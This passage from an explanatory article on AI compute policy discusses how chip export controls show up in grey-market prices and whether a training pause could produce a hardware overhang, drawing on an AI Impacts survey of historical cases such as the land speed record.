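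The high price of chips on this grey market suggests that export controls limit supply, even though, as critics can point out, some chips still get through. If smugglers could bring in as many chips as buyers wanted, competition between them would push the price down towards the cost of smuggling.

#### Why the effect on risk is still unknown

A few weeks of prices can suggest that compute became scarcer for some buyers, but they can't show whether anyone trained a less dangerous model or committed less fraud as a result. Existing data centres still had months to comply, developers could keep using chips they already had, and serious harms are too rare for a change to appear in so short a time.

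The longer-term effect on risk is uncertain. Less compute could delay the next leading Chinese open-weight models, which would slow the spread of dangerous capabilities to people who download those models. But scarcity also encourages developers to find more efficient training methods, which others can copy. Freedom Bunker reports that China's large technology companies are moving much of their 2027 chip budgets to domestic suppliers such as Huawei. If these suppliers' chips become good enough, future US controls will have less effect.

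Researchers could learn more by tracking the size of Chinese training runs and the lag of open-weight models over the next year or two. They would still have to separate the rule's effect from that of Nvidia's own restrictions.

### Could a pause lead to a sudden jump?

Some governments might go further and forbid the training of more capable models for a time. One objection is that hardware would keep improving and accumulating during the pause. Once the pause ended, developers could immediately train much larger models, and capabilities could jump with little time to adapt. Researchers call this a hardware overhang.

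The possible size of the jump depends on what the pause covers. If compute per dollar keeps improving by 49 per cent a year, a fixed budget buys about 7 times as much compute after five years. Without a pause, training compute growing fourfold a year would have risen about 1,000-fold over the same period. To return to that trend immediately, a developer would have to spend about 140 times as much on one run as before. Developers with large stocks of chips for inference might provide part of the extra compute by switching those chips to training. If researchers also kept improving training methods threefold a year, the original budget would achieve as much as about 1,800 times that budget did before the pause.

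*Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, by the research group AI Impacts, checked several hundred graphs of technological progress. It looked for cases where an outside event interrupted a steady trend and progress was then unusually fast because some important input had improved in the meantime. It found no good example.

The closest case was the land speed record. The Second World War stopped progress in 1939, while engineers went on to develop jet engines for aircraft. Private buyers couldn't easily get these engines until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time, and speeds rose very fast for two years. But they didn't quite reach the old trend, and progress then stalled again.

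Optical cables fit the expected pattern better on a graph, but their pause occurred because engineers needed three separate technical improvements at once to build the next generation. The paper also considered American Prohibition, which banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933, but found no data on production costs before and after.

AI Impacts suggests several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. For example, strict guidelines replaced the 1974 halt to experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Investors and skilled workers may also leave a field during a ban. And since AI developers buy so many of the most advanced chips, a pause could slow improvements in the chips.

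That last reason is weaker if a pause covers only training. Companies would still want better chips to run existing models, so manufacturers would keep improving them. The historical search is also limited, because few technologies have been suddenly banned while their main input kept improving. The lack of examples gives reason to doubt that a jump would automatically follow a pause, but it doesn't rule one out, and the author still considers an overhang plausible.

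A government could reduce the danger by ending the pause gradually, for instance by letting the largest permitted training run grow fourfold each year. It would then have to enforce the limit on more developers, because after five years of the same improvement in hardware, a run that cost $100 million before the pause would cost about $14 million.
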